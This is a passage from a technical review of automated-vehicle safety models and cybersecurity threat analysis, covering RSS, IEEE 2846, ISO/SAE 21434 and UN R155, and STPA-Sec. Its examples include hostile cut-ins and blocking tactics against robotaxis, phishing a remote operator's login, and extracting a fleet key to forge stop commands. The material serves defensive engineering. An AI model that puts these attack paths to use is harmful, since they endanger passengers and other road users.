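Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerating at up to 3 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car can brake at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 7.9 metres before it starts to brake, reaching 16.5 m/s, and another 34.0 metres while braking. The front car stops in 14.1 metres. The safe distance is therefore 7.9 + 34.0 − 14.1 = 27.8 metres.

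Comparing the stopping points is enough here because the front car brakes harder, so the gap is smallest once both cars have stopped. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the formula can fail when the rear car has the better brakes. Swapping the two braking figures in the example makes the formula give a safe distance of zero, although the cars would collide while both were still moving. The original proof assumes that the front car brakes harder, and Koopman and colleagues added a correction for the other case.

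### What the proof guarantees

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is shorter than the safe distance. Once the response time has passed, the rear vehicle must brake at a rate of at least *b* until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped and the gap is still too short, it must stay stopped.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a vehicle following these rules will never hit the car ahead. The vehicle starts in a safe situation. Whenever its situation becomes dangerous, the required response prevents a collision until the gap is safe again or the vehicle has stopped, and the same argument applies to the next dangerous situation. The researchers also add similar rules for sideways movement and show that if every car on a multi-lane road follows both sets of rules, no cars will collide.

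If only the automated vehicle follows the rules, the guarantee is weaker. The vehicle will not cause a collision, provided that its sensors and brakes perform as assumed, but it may still be in one if another driver goes outside the model's bounds, for example by braking harder than *B* or by reversing. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), a formal introduction to the model, compares a crash caused by someone's reckless cut-in to one caused by a comet, since the vehicle is not responsible for either. This comparison is reasonable as a point about responsibility, but a hostile driver, unlike a comet, can choose a target and try again.

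The model also has no theorem showing that the vehicle will reach its destination, so a vehicle that never left its depot would satisfy the proof. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do want RSS to allow agile driving, and they warn that an overly defensive vehicle would confuse other drivers and block traffic.

### Leaving the bounds

An attacker who wants a crash can do something the model assumes nobody will do. Suppose the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. It stops in 11.3 metres, and the vehicle behind, starting from the model's safe distance of 27.8 metres, needs another 2.8 metres to avoid a collision. In the worst case, it hits the front car at about 17 km/h.

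The worst case is unlikely, however, because it requires the vehicle to be accelerating as hard as it can when the attacker brakes. At a steady 15 m/s, the vehicle would stop with about 3.5 metres to spare. An attacker who exceeds the bounds only slightly may therefore not cause a collision.

A close cut-in is more dangerous. If the attacker moves in 5 metres ahead at 15 m/s and immediately brakes at 8 m/s², the automated vehicle travels 7.5 metres before it starts to brake. Even with brakes as good as the attacker's, it will hit the attacker unless it can steer away. Under RSS, the attacker is responsible, which would matter in court and to someone staging a crash for insurance money but does not protect the passenger from injury.

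### Staying inside the bounds

An attacker can delay the vehicle without breaking any of the assumptions. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s on a clear multi-lane road. The attacker pulls in 28 metres ahead at the same speed, just over the safe distance, then slows to 10 m/s, braking at 2 m/s², a quarter of the braking the model allows for. The vehicle has to slow down too, and can settle 15.7 metres behind, the safe distance at the lower speed. When the vehicle changes lane, or the attacker lets it speed up again, the attacker repeats the manoeuvre. If the vehicle spends half its time behind the attacker at 10 m/s, its average speed falls to about 12.5 m/s.

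A more aggressive attacker could cut in 14 metres ahead without slowing down. This breaks the second rule of RSS, though the attacker's speed, acceleration and braking may be within the bounds. The attacker would be to blame for a crash, but the fifth rule still requires the automated vehicle to avoid one and return to a safe distance if it can. The automated vehicle has to drop back 14 metres each time, and if the speed limit is 15 m/s, it cannot lawfully make up the lost distance. One such cut-in every 10 seconds would reduce its average speed to 13.6 m/s.

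The attacker can also stop completely. When both cars are stationary, the safe distance in the example is about 66 centimetres. A vehicle with less room than that in front of it must not move forward, however long the other car stays there. The man in Denver who parked his Corolla across robotaxis' paths could have kept a vehicle running RSS waiting in this way, and the proof would still have held because there would have been no collision.

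Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) cannot distinguish a campaign of repeated cut-ins from ordinary traffic because its proof treats each dangerous situation separately. The formulas apply in the same way to a vehicle that has just given way 20 times and to one that has just joined the road. This makes the proof manageable, but a developer who wants the vehicle to respond to such a pattern has to extend RSS.

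### Cut-ins in real traffic

Some drivers already leave automated vehicles less room than human-driven cars when cutting in. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) analysed recordings from Waymo vehicles on highways and other main roads, and found 706 cut-ins in front of a Waymo and 3,172 in front of human-driven cars nearby. The median gap was 7.6 metres for the Waymos and 9.6 metres for the other cars. However, gaps under 5 metres were less common for the Waymos (9.1% of cut-ins, against 14.4%).

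The researchers suggest that some drivers deliberately exploit the Waymo's caution, while others have unconsciously learned that it brakes reliably. A simpler explanation may be that drivers need less room when they are pulling away. The median car that cut in front of a Waymo was going 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo, compared with 3.8 km/h faster for cars that cut in front of human-driven cars. Alhuraish and colleagues still found shorter gaps in front of the Waymos when they compared vehicles travelling at similar speeds, but they did not match the cases on this difference in speed.

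The Waymos also slowed only a little after a cut-in, by a median of 2.4 km/h in the first two seconds, compared with 1.4 km/h for human-driven cars. At these speeds, a vehicle that strictly applied RSS with the figures from the worked example would need a gap of about 18 metres, so it would have to drop back after most of the cut-ins.

Other software gives way much more. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the latest version of Autoware in simulation, running 36 cut-in cases three times each at several levels of difficulty. Autoware never crashed in these cases, but it over-reacted in 81% of them. It also hit people crossing the road away from a crosswalk in 79% of cases, so its caution towards cars cutting in does not show that it is cautious in general, or safe.

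### What IEEE 2846 asks developers to assume

RSS is one company's model. IEEE 2846, which the standards body IEEE published in April 2022, applies to safety models of any design. Most of the assumptions on its minimum list are upper or lower bounds on movement, and developers have to find suitable values for them. An overview of the nearly finished draft from IEEE (2022) includes these examples:

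| Situation | Assumptions about the other road user |
|---|---|
| Driving behind someone | Hardest braking |
| Driving beside someone | Highest sideways speed and acceleration; longest response time |
| Driving with someone close behind | Highest acceleration; weakest braking; longest response time |
| Pedestrian or cyclist crossing | Highest speed; longest response time |

The assumptions about the driver behind depend on that driver's cooperation, so a hostile driver may not meet them. ISO 26262's controllability rating also depends on such cooperation.

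The standard accounts for people breaking traffic rules. According to the overview, pedestrians may cross against a signal and drivers may ignore the right of way. Neither the overview nor the official scope on IEEE's *WG* page mentions malicious or deliberate behaviour, so whether the assumptions cover a hostile manoeuvre depends on the definition of "reasonably foreseeable", which the overview gives as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

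This definition does not depend on motive, which avoids the dispute over feature abuse in ISO 21448. A hostile cut-in counts if cut-ins like it happen often enough, whoever makes them. The rate at which people park in front of robotaxis has been measurable since the Denver incidents, but a new trick has no measurable rate until somebody tries it, and developers could disagree before then about whether it is "credible". The bounds also cover how a road user moves but not how often the same person repeats a movement, so every cut-in in a campaign could fall within them.

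The standard's scope excludes errors in perception and prediction, which some of the ACERO attacks exploited. According to the scope statement, the standard also does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

IEEE has since added two documents. IEEE 3321, a recommended practice from April 2025, explains how to choose and validate values for the assumptions and, according to the summary in IEEE (2024), how to update them as a situation develops. An amendment, IEEE 2846a, adds scenarios and types of road user. According to a status report by IEEE (2026), it dates from May 2026, with a formal reissue due that summer. The amendment's published scope does not mention hostile behaviour either. The working group's eight voting members include Zoox and Waymo, and Waymo has plenty of experience of people blocking its vehicles. The group planned to consider new projects at a workshop in July 2026.

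### The cost of wider bounds

If an attacker leaves the bounds, a natural response is to widen them. The table shows how this would change the worked example at 15 m/s. The last column assumes a lane full of 4.5-metre-long cars, all keeping the safe distance.

| Hardest braking assumed for the car in front | Safe distance | Cars per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 23.2 m | 1,950 |
| 8 m/s² | 27.8 m | 1,670 |
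| 10 m/s² | 30.7 m | 1,540 |
| No limit | 41.9 m | 1,160 |

If there is no limit on how hard the car ahead is assumed to brake, the vehicle has to treat every car ahead as if it were already stopped, which, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note, would prevent normal traffic. By contrast, raising the limit from 8 to 10 m/s² adds only about 3 metres or less to the following distance. German rules for automated driving already allow developers to assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s², according to IEEE's 2022 overview.

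Even a generous limit on how hard other cars can brake may occasionally be wrong. Koopman and colleagues note that most cars cannot brake harder than about 10 m/s², but some with better tyres or brakes could. The automated vehicle's own braking also varies with conditions, so a following distance that is safe on an icy hill would be far too long on a dry, flat road. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the ODD into small parts with separate bounds, so that the vehicle needs its longest gaps only in the worst conditions. This would help with weather and slopes, but a hostile driver can appear in any part of the ODD.

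The model's defenders argue that there has to be a limit to the behaviour a vehicle allows for. Mobileye gives the example of a residential street with parked cars on both sides. A vehicle that allowed for a child riding out at high speed on an electric bike would have to drive more slowly than any human does there. The company wants regulators to decide how much risk is reasonable. Shashua (2017), in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, rejects the charge that RSS exists to protect manufacturers from liability. He says it requires vehicles to avoid accidents as well as blame, and allows them to go around a double-parked car. Going around would also help against some blocking attacks, if there were room to pass.

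This is a good reply to demands for protection against every possible manoeuvre, but it does less to address an attacker who stays within the assumed bounds. Widening those bounds would help the attacker. If the vehicle assumed no limit on braking, a cut-in 14 metres ahead would force it back 28 metres instead of 14. The longer gap would also give other cars more room to cut in. A vehicle that learned to expect the worst from a particular driver, and so left that driver more space, would be easier to delay.

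The vehicle can instead defend its gap. *Anti-bullying Adaptive Cruise Control* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2024) describes a cruise control that estimates a neighbouring driver's style from recent movements. If the driver hesitates, the vehicle speeds up, within safety limits, to make the gap look too small. In simulation this prevented close cut-ins and improved traffic flow. But if the driver seems aggressive, the system gives way to avoid provoking them, so a determined attacker could still get in.

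## Threat analysis under ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155

Hazard analysis and formal driving models are based on ordinary traffic, so they do not easily account for people who intend harm. Cybersecurity engineers in the car industry do plan for attackers, working mainly from UN Regulation 155 and ISO/SAE 21434, which includes threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Both documents cover determined attackers, but mainly those who target the vehicle's electronics.

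### What ISO/SAE 21434 protects

ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) defines cybersecurity as a "condition in which assets are sufficiently protected against threat scenarios" to a vehicle's systems, functions and electronic components. The definition relies on several other terms:

- An asset is an "object that has value, or contributes to value", such as a braking command or an encryption key.
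- A cybersecurity property is an attribute of an asset that can be worth protecting. The usual ones are confidentiality (outsiders cannot read it), integrity (nobody has altered or forged it) and availability (it is there when needed).
- A damage scenario is a harmful consequence that involves the vehicle and affects a road user.
- A threat scenario is a potential cause of damage that works by compromising a property of an asset.
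- An attack path is the set of deliberate actions that brings a threat scenario about.

In ISO/SAE 21434, "road user" includes passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, motorists and vehicle owners, so the standard covers harm to a wide range of people. Engineers have to analyse only the electrical and electronic systems of series-production vehicles. Prototypes are outside the standard's scope. External systems such as a company's servers are also outside it, though engineers may consider them.

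### A forged stop command

*Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) divides a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) into seven activities: identifying assets, identifying threat scenarios, rating impact, analysing attack paths, rating their feasibility, determining the risk and deciding how to treat it. The following example uses illustrative ratings for a robotaxi whose operator can send it a stop command by radio.

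The engineers first define the item, the set of components that performs the function. Here it consists of the vehicle's mobile-network unit, the gateway that passes messages to its other computers, and the part of the ADS that acts on the stop command. The main asset is the stop command itself. *Report on Cyber-Threat Analysis in Autonomous Vehicular Ecosystems*, a study by Cassou-Mounat, Deniau and colleagues from a French research project, lists remote control commands among the data that need integrity, authenticity and availability.

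In the damage scenario, the robotaxi brakes to a halt in a motorway lane and a lorry runs into it. The threat scenario is that an attacker forges the stop command, which violates the command's integrity.

The engineers then rate the impact in four categories, each on a scale of negligible, moderate, major and severe:

| Category | Consequence of the forged stop | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Life-threatening injuries in a rear-end collision | Severe |
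| Operational | The vehicle stops working and blocks a lane | Major |
| Financial | Repairs and lost fares | Moderate |
| Privacy | None | Negligible |

The safety ratings follow the severity classes of ISO 26262, so "severe" corresponds to S3. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) supports a high rating for a sudden stop, arguing that immediate emergency braking is a hazard even when the cause is an accidental loss of connection. The operational and financial categories make a TARA broader than a hazard analysis under ISO 26262 or ISO 21448, which count only injury as harm. Stranding a robotaxi passenger can therefore be rated above negligible even if no one is injured.

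Next, the engineers look for attack paths. Suppose they find two:

- The attacker tricks a member of the operator's staff into revealing a login, enters the control software and sends the command.
- The attacker buys a network unit of the same type, extracts its secret key in a laboratory and uses the key to forge a command. This works only if all the vehicles share one key.

### Rating feasibility and risk

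The standard does not prescribe a way to rate feasibility, but an annex gives three examples. The most detailed one assigns points for five factors, and more points mean a harder attack. The table shows the scale, as Breier and Hou reproduce it, and illustrative scores for the two paths.

| Factor | Points | Stolen login | Extracted key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 | 4 | 17 |
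| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 | 3 | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | | 14 | 30 |

An attack with a total of 0 to 13 has high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The stolen login therefore rates medium and the extracted key very low. When several paths lead to the same threat scenario, engineers can use the highest rating, because an attacker can choose the easiest path. The forged command therefore has medium feasibility.

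Feasibility and impact together give a risk value from 1 to 5. Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*, reproduce the standard's example matrix:

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

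The forged stop has a safety risk of 4 and an operational risk of 3. One of the standard's examples also has a risk of 4. In it, an attacker breaks into a car's navigation computer over Bluetooth and switches off the headlamps at night with a false command, and the car hits a tree.

In the last step, treatment, the company can avoid the risk by removing the remote stop function, reduce it with security measures, share it (through a contract or insurance, for example) or retain it. If it shares the risk, or retains it based on certain assumptions, it has to record its reasons in a "cybersecurity claim", which it may need to monitor.

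Suppose the company requires a physical security token for every login, and its engineers judge that an attacker would now need six months instead of one. The total for that path rises from 14 to 27, its feasibility falls to very low, and the safety risk falls from 4 to 2. The company could instead program the vehicle to pull over somewhere safe when it receives a remote stop command. If this reduces the safety impact to moderate, the safety risk also falls to 2, but the operational risk stays at 3 because the attacker can still take the vehicle out of service.

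The feasibility rating suits deliberate attacks because, unlike the exposure rating in ISO 26262, it does not depend on how often something happens. But none of its five factors measures whether anyone wants to carry out the attack or what would deter them, so an attack with no obvious motive gets the same score as an equally easy one that people carry out every week.

### How much the ratings can vary

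The standard's other two example methods can give very different results from the points system. The simplest is based only on how close the attacker has to get. Feasibility is high for an attack over a network, medium for one from an adjacent network, low if the attacker needs local access, and very low if the attacker needs physical access. By this method, the stolen login would rate high and the risk of the forged stop would rise to 5.

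The remaining method borrows a formula from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank software flaws:

*E* = 8.22 × *V* × *C* × *P* × *U*

*V* represents the attacker's distance, *C* the complexity of the attack, *P* the access rights it needs and *U* whether a user must take some action. For physical access, *V* is 0.20 and the product of the other three is at most 0.556, so *E* cannot exceed 0.91. This counts as very low, a rating that covers values up to 1.05.

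Breier and Hou object that both methods rate the feasibility of every physical attack as very low, however well engineers have protected the component. Extracting the key to a whole fleet through an open debugging port gets the same rating as extracting a key from a tested security chip. With the standard's example matrix, neither attack can have a risk value above 2.

The points system avoids this ceiling, but its results depend heavily on who the attacker is and what other people have already published. Breier and Hou scored an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt a security check. The same attack on the same component received all four feasibility ratings depending on those two assumptions, and its risk for a major impact ranged from 1 to 4. Publication matters so much because the first attacker may need months of experiments, while a follower needs only the instructions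 and the equipment.

Likewise, if somebody published a way to steal the login that a merely proficient attacker could use within a week, the total would fall from 14 to 8, the feasibility would become high, and the risk would rise from 4 to 5 without any change to the vehicle. A company therefore has to repeat its ratings as attacks become known. If a TARA included tricks that people can copy from a video, like the cones in San Francisco, the company would have to repeat those ratings too.

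### STRIDE, attack trees, EVITA and HEAVENS

A TARA can miss threats if the engineers' list of them is incomplete, and ISO/SAE 21434 lets engineers choose how to compile that list. One common method is STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist named after the initials of six kinds of threat. Engineers consider each kind in turn for the connections between parts of a system. Marques and colleagues give the property that each kind of threat violates, and the table's last column shows how each kind applies to the remote stop function.

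| Threat | Property violated | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | An outsider poses as the operator's staff |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone changes "pull over" to "stop now" |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | An employee denies having sent a command |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An outsider reads the vehicle's location |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of messages keeps real commands from arriving |
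| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A junior employee gains power to stop the whole fleet |

STRIDE helps engineers find threat scenarios but does not show how someone would carry them out, so they can use an attack tree for that. They write the attacker's goal at the top, such as "the vehicle obeys a forged stop command", then divide it into the different ways of achieving it, and divide those into smaller steps. In this example, using a stolen login and using an extracted key would be separate branches. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) describes this as a top-down approach, in contrast to starting from known weaknesses and working out what an attacker could do with them.

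An attack tree also helps analysts rate feasibility. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) describes a tool that scores each attack method on the five factors and assigns the scores of the most feasible path to the top of the tree.

Engineers can use either EVITA or HEAVENS for much of a TARA, while STRIDE covers only the search for threats. According to Breier and Hou, EVITA combines attack trees with a points rating adapted from ISO/IEC 18045, a standard for evaluating the security of computer products. ISO/SAE 21434 derives its five factors from the same standard. HEAVENS 2.0 adds damage scenarios and attack-path analysis to the older HEAVENS method, which brings it into line with ISO/SAE 21434.

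Engineers can also consult catalogues of known attacks. Marques and colleagues linked STRIDE to CAPEC, a public catalogue of more than 500 attack patterns, and used its ratings of likelihood and skill to estimate feasibility. They rated the risk of the headlamp attack at 3, compared with 4 in the standard's example. They suggest that their figure may be more realistic, but they compared only two attacks, so the difference is better evidence that the choice of method affects the result. A catalogue of computer attacks is also unlikely to help engineers identify physical interference, such as someone stopping a vehicle with a traffic cone.

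### UN Regulation 155

ISO/SAE 21434 is voluntary, but manufacturers must comply with UN Regulation 155 to get a vehicle approved in countries that apply it. According to Carnegie Endowment's *Computers on Wheels* (2022), the European Union would apply the rules to new vehicle types from July 2022 and to existing designs from July 2024. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so Waymo does not need this approval for its robotaxis in Denver or San Francisco.

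The current consolidated text of *UN Regulation No. 155* (UN Economic Commission for Europe, 2025) has separate requirements for the manufacturer and for each vehicle type.

The manufacturer needs a cybersecurity management system, a set of processes for finding, assessing, treating and monitoring risks during development, production and the years after production ends. A national approval authority assesses the system and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The authority can check the system at any time and withdraw the certificate if the manufacturer no longer meets the requirements. At least once a year, the manufacturer must report what its monitoring has found, including new attacks, and confirm that its protections still work.

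For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment", put proportionate protections in place and test them. The vehicle must also be able to record data that helps investigators analyse an attack. The authority, or a testing organisation acting for it, checks the documents and tests a sample of the protections on a real vehicle, concentrating on high risks. The authority must refuse approval if, for instance, the manufacturer has not considered all the threats in Annex 5.

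UN Regulation 155 does not require manufacturers to follow ISO/SAE 21434. A footnote cites the standard as an example of the risk-assessment knowledge that the authority's staff should have. It also cites ISO 26262 and the 2019 version of ISO 21448, so an assessor should know something about hazards that arise without any intrusion.

### The threat list in Annex 5

Part A of Annex 5 lists threats in seven groups:

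- back-end servers
- communication channels
- software updates
- unintended human actions that help an attacker
- external connections
- the vehicle's data and code
- weaknesses in design and hardware

Most entries in the annex describe familiar computer attacks, such as viruses, stolen keys and malicious updates. The table shows the entries most closely related to sensors, the vehicle's surroundings or the manipulation of people, with the countermeasures the annex prescribes.

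| Entry | Threat | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | Forged messages, such as V2X or satellite-positioning messages | Verify the authenticity and integrity of messages |
| 4.2 | One attacker posing as many vehicles (a Sybil attack) | Store cryptographic keys securely |
| 6.1 | Accepting information from an untrusted source | Verify the authenticity and integrity of messages |
| 15.1 | Tricking an owner, operator or maintenance engineer into enabling an attack | Limit each person's access rights |
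| 16.3 | Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Apply security controls to systems with remote access |
| 32.1 | Tampering with hardware, or with what a sensor measures | Prevent and detect unauthorised access |

Some threat entries in UN Regulation 155 are narrower than their wording suggests. "Accepting information from an unreliable or untrusted source" could describe a robotaxi that obeys a fake traffic officer, but it is listed under communication channels, and its countermeasure concerns messages. A vehicle can't verify an officer's hand signal by checking a digital signature, as it can with a radio message.

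Entry 16.3, on interference with short range wireless systems or sensors, best fits attacks such as blinding a camera. Its scope is unclear because "short range wireless" may describe the sensors as well as the systems, and because the entry falls under a heading about manipulating a vehicle's connectivity. The sensor example in entry 32.1 is a magnet held against a gearbox sensor, which has little to do with how an automated vehicle perceives the road.

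Entry 15.1 covers the manipulation of people, but only those on the vehicle's side, for example when a caller persuades a support worker to reveal a password. A Sybil attack uses false messages to create imaginary traffic, whereas the driver in Denver blocked robotaxis with a real car.

The list contains nothing about altered road signs, objects in the road, pedestrians or the drivers of other vehicles. Altered signs were already a familiar concern, and the Carnegie Endowment mentioned them in 2022. The gap is probably there because the regulation applies to nearly all road vehicles with electronic controls, and most of them have a human driver who can recognise a defaced sign or drive around a box. Cassou-Mounat and colleagues note that the annex is not specific to automated driving.

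In their own analysis, Cassou-Mounat and colleagues add a "roadside" attacker, who alters a vehicle's surroundings so that it makes wrong or dangerous decisions, for example by painting signs, adding objects or blinding sensors. This would cover someone who puts a cone on the road. It fits a hostile driver or pedestrian less well, because they define this attacker by the effect on "sensor observations" and refer mostly to attacks on sensors.

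Annex 5 is a minimum list. Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", and the regulation defines a threat broadly, as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system, an organisation or a person, so a manufacturer could reasonably include blocking attacks. However, the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and a person standing in the road does not threaten a component in any ordinary sense. An authority would therefore have a much weaker case for refusing approval because a manufacturer had ignored such people than because it had omitted a listed threat.

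### Revisions and companion documents

The regulation has changed only slightly since it took effect in 2021. GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle regulations, lists three supplements. The most relevant is Supplement 2, which the UN forum adopted in June 2023 and which aimed to improve the explanations and examples of spoofing (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R155*, 2023). The older text of entry 4.1, which Cassou-Mounat and colleagues reproduce, gives the example of false radio messages sent to vehicles in a platoon. The current text refers instead to messages that vehicles use to announce their presence or coordinate manoeuvres. The entry still covers only false messages about a manoeuvre, not a hostile manoeuvre itself.

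A British proposal of April 2026 deals with almost the same problem as the forged stop command. As GlobalAutoRegs summarises the reasoning, the new UN rules on automated driving let an operator shut down an ADS remotely, so a hacker who broke into the operator's systems could send the vehicle unauthorised requests. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to manage risks from their suppliers, but an operator is a customer. The United Kingdom therefore proposes amending Annex 5 so that manufacturers identify the risks that operators create and tell operators what security their workstations need. The added threats include false messages, malicious code and denial of service, but they do not include behaviour on the road.

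Other proposals from 2026 concern the approval of separate components, vehicles modified by another company, and a requirement that the same authority issue both the manufacturer's certificate and the vehicle approval. These are mostly administrative, and none of the summaries mentions hostile road users.

ISO/SAE 21434 is also under revision. In *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, Krzeszewski (2025), co-convener of the joint working group, described opportunities to improve existing concepts, introduce new ones and add guidance. Breier and Hou were still using the 2021 edition in October 2026.

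A companion document, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, is nearer completion. It covers cybersecurity assurance levels, which determine how rigorous the engineering work must be, and introduces "targeted attack feasibility". According to HORIBA MIRA (2025), an engineering company, this is the feasibility rating engineers want an attack to have once their protections are in place. For the forged stop, a company might set a target of "very low" before designing the login system. DIN lists a draft from July 2026, and Breier and Hou described the document as "under publication" that October.

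ISO's draft *Road vehicles — Guidelines for auditing cybersecurity engineering*, now in its approval phase, will replace a 2022 document on auditing management systems. The draft follows the processes in ISO/SAE 21434, so it is more likely to make audits consistent than to widen the range of threats they cover.

### An asset with a property to violate

A TARA works well for the forged command because engineers can identify what the attacker violated. The command lacked integrity because the operator did not send it. Engineers can then address the threat by making the vehicle verify where commands come from.

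A violated property is harder to identify when someone parks in front of a robotaxi. The vehicle's sensor data are accurate, its internal commands are genuine and nobody has read anything confidential. Under ISO/SAE 21434, a threat scenario must compromise a property of an asset, so an engineer who considers only data, keys and messages has no threat scenario to record.

Availability offers a way around this. The standard's definition of an asset is wide enough to include the driving function or the journey itself, and Cassou-Mounat and colleagues list the journey among the functions to protect. If the journey is an asset, a person who prevents the vehicle from continuing has arguably violated the journey's availability. The vehicle's caution could then be the weakness that the attacker exploits, because the standard defines a weakness as a "defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable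 behaviour", which does not have to be a mistake.

Whether this argument succeeds depends on what the driving function is supposed to do. When PlanFuzz made Apollo stop for a bicycle parked off the road, the vehicle could have continued safely, so the function was arguably unavailable. Wan and colleagues took this view when they called such attacks "semantic denial of service". But when a person is standing at the bumper, yielding is part of the function, and the planner does it correctly. An engineer could still call the journey unavailable, but the usual security controls would not restore it.

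## Other threat models for connected and automated vehicles

A TARA starts from assets, but not all threat models do. Some combine safety and security analysis, while others concern what a vehicle perceives or the radio messages it receives.

| Threat model | Who the attacker is | What the attacker can touch | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAHARA | Someone attacking the vehicle's electronics | Components and the connections between them | Breaking a safety goal |
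| STPA-Sec | Anyone who can cause an unsafe action | Anything that influences how the vehicle is controlled, including the street | A loss that the analysts have listed |
| Attacks on perception | Someone near the road | Signs, surfaces, and the light or signals that reach the sensors | A wrong detection, and ideally a wrong manoeuvre |
| False V2X messages | Another road user with valid credentials | The content of their own messages | A vehicle that acts on a false report |

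### SAHARA

Macher, Sporer and colleagues (2015), in *SAHARA*, combined the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 with the STRIDE checklist. They argued that engineers could no longer assume that safety systems were immune to security risks, because vehicles were becoming more connected. *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods* (2017) describes the procedure:

1. Engineers carry out the usual hazard analysis and set safety goals.
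2. They use STRIDE to list ways of attacking the system.
3. They rate each threat by the resources and know-how it requires and by how critical it is.
4. They combine the ratings into a security level.
5. They pass any threat with a criticality above 2, meaning that it may violate a safety goal, to the safety engineers for further analysis.

This works well for a forged braking command, which a safety team might otherwise leave to the security team, but less well for a man standing at a robotaxi's bumper. He needs almost no resources or know-how, so those two ratings would make the threat look serious. But the safety goals come from an analysis of malfunctions, and he causes none, so the last step would probably exclude him.

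*strideSEA* (2025), which proposes a different STRIDE-based method, criticises SAHARA for rating impact only qualitatively and for not leading to recommended security controls.

### STPA-Sec and the man at the bumper

*An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020) classifies SAHARA as a component-based method and contrasts it with methods that start from the whole system. One of these is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which analysts use to find accidents that can happen even when every part works. They treat the system as a set of controllers, such as a planner or a support worker, that issue commands and receive feedback, and look for circumstances in which a command would be dangerous. STPA-Sec, which *UniSTPA* (2025) credits to Young and Leveson, extends the method to deliberate causes.

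The steps below apply the method from *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) to an example in which attackers surround a robotaxi with a passenger inside.

The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, which here are injuries to a passenger or to anyone outside the vehicle. They then list the system states that could lead to a loss, such as the vehicle getting too close to a person or staying where its passenger is in danger. STPA calls these states hazards, and STPA-Sec calls them vulnerabilities.

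Next, they draw the control structure. Support staff can send instructions to the planner, the planner sends a path and speed to the motion controls, and the sensors and the passenger's help button provide feedback.

The analysts then take each command and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the planner's command to stay still, the results might be:

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
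|---|---|
| The planner does not give it | The vehicle drives on while a pedestrian is in its path |
| The planner gives it in the wrong place | The vehicle stops on a railway crossing |
| The planner gives it at the wrong time | The vehicle stops only after reaching the pedestrian |
| The command lasts too long or ends too soon | The vehicle stays still while people smash its windows |

Finally, the analysts work out what could cause each unsafe command. The vehicle might stay still during an attack because someone is deliberately standing in front of it. The planner may represent that person only as a pedestrian to yield to, and have no way to record that an attack is under way. Support staff may also have instructions not to move a vehicle while someone is nearby, as Waymo's staff told passengers in San Francisco.

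The hostile road user therefore fits into STPA-Sec, though only at the last step. The analysts could find the unsafe command without first identifying an attacker or an asset with a violated property. They also did not need to estimate how often people attack robotaxis, because in STPA they consider each command in a worst-case environment.

The result of STPA still depends on the list of losses and hazards. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) applied STPA to a fully automated vehicle and found 27 unsafe control actions. One resulting constraint was that the driving computer must always provide a valid trajectory on a highway. The paper's example of a hazardous event was losing control of the steering on a highway. An analysis that starts only from events like that could easily miss the case of a trapped passenger.

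STPA-Sec also does not resolve the conflict it uncovers. The vehicle should leave when its passenger is under attack, and it should not drive at anyone, but it cannot do both when one person stands in front of it and another behind. The basic method does not rank risks either, though UniSTPA describes work by Liu and colleagues that ranked them by combining a related method with STRIDE and a probability model.

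### Signs, patches and projected images

An attack on perception requires no access to the vehicle's computers. Dede, Hamon and colleagues surveyed the subject in *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 report for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). They described five hypothetical attack scenarios. In the one closest to a roadside attack, someone puts stickers on a sign, alters lane markings or projects light onto them. They rated the possible impact as medium to high but the risk of it spreading as low, because only vehicles passing that spot are affected.

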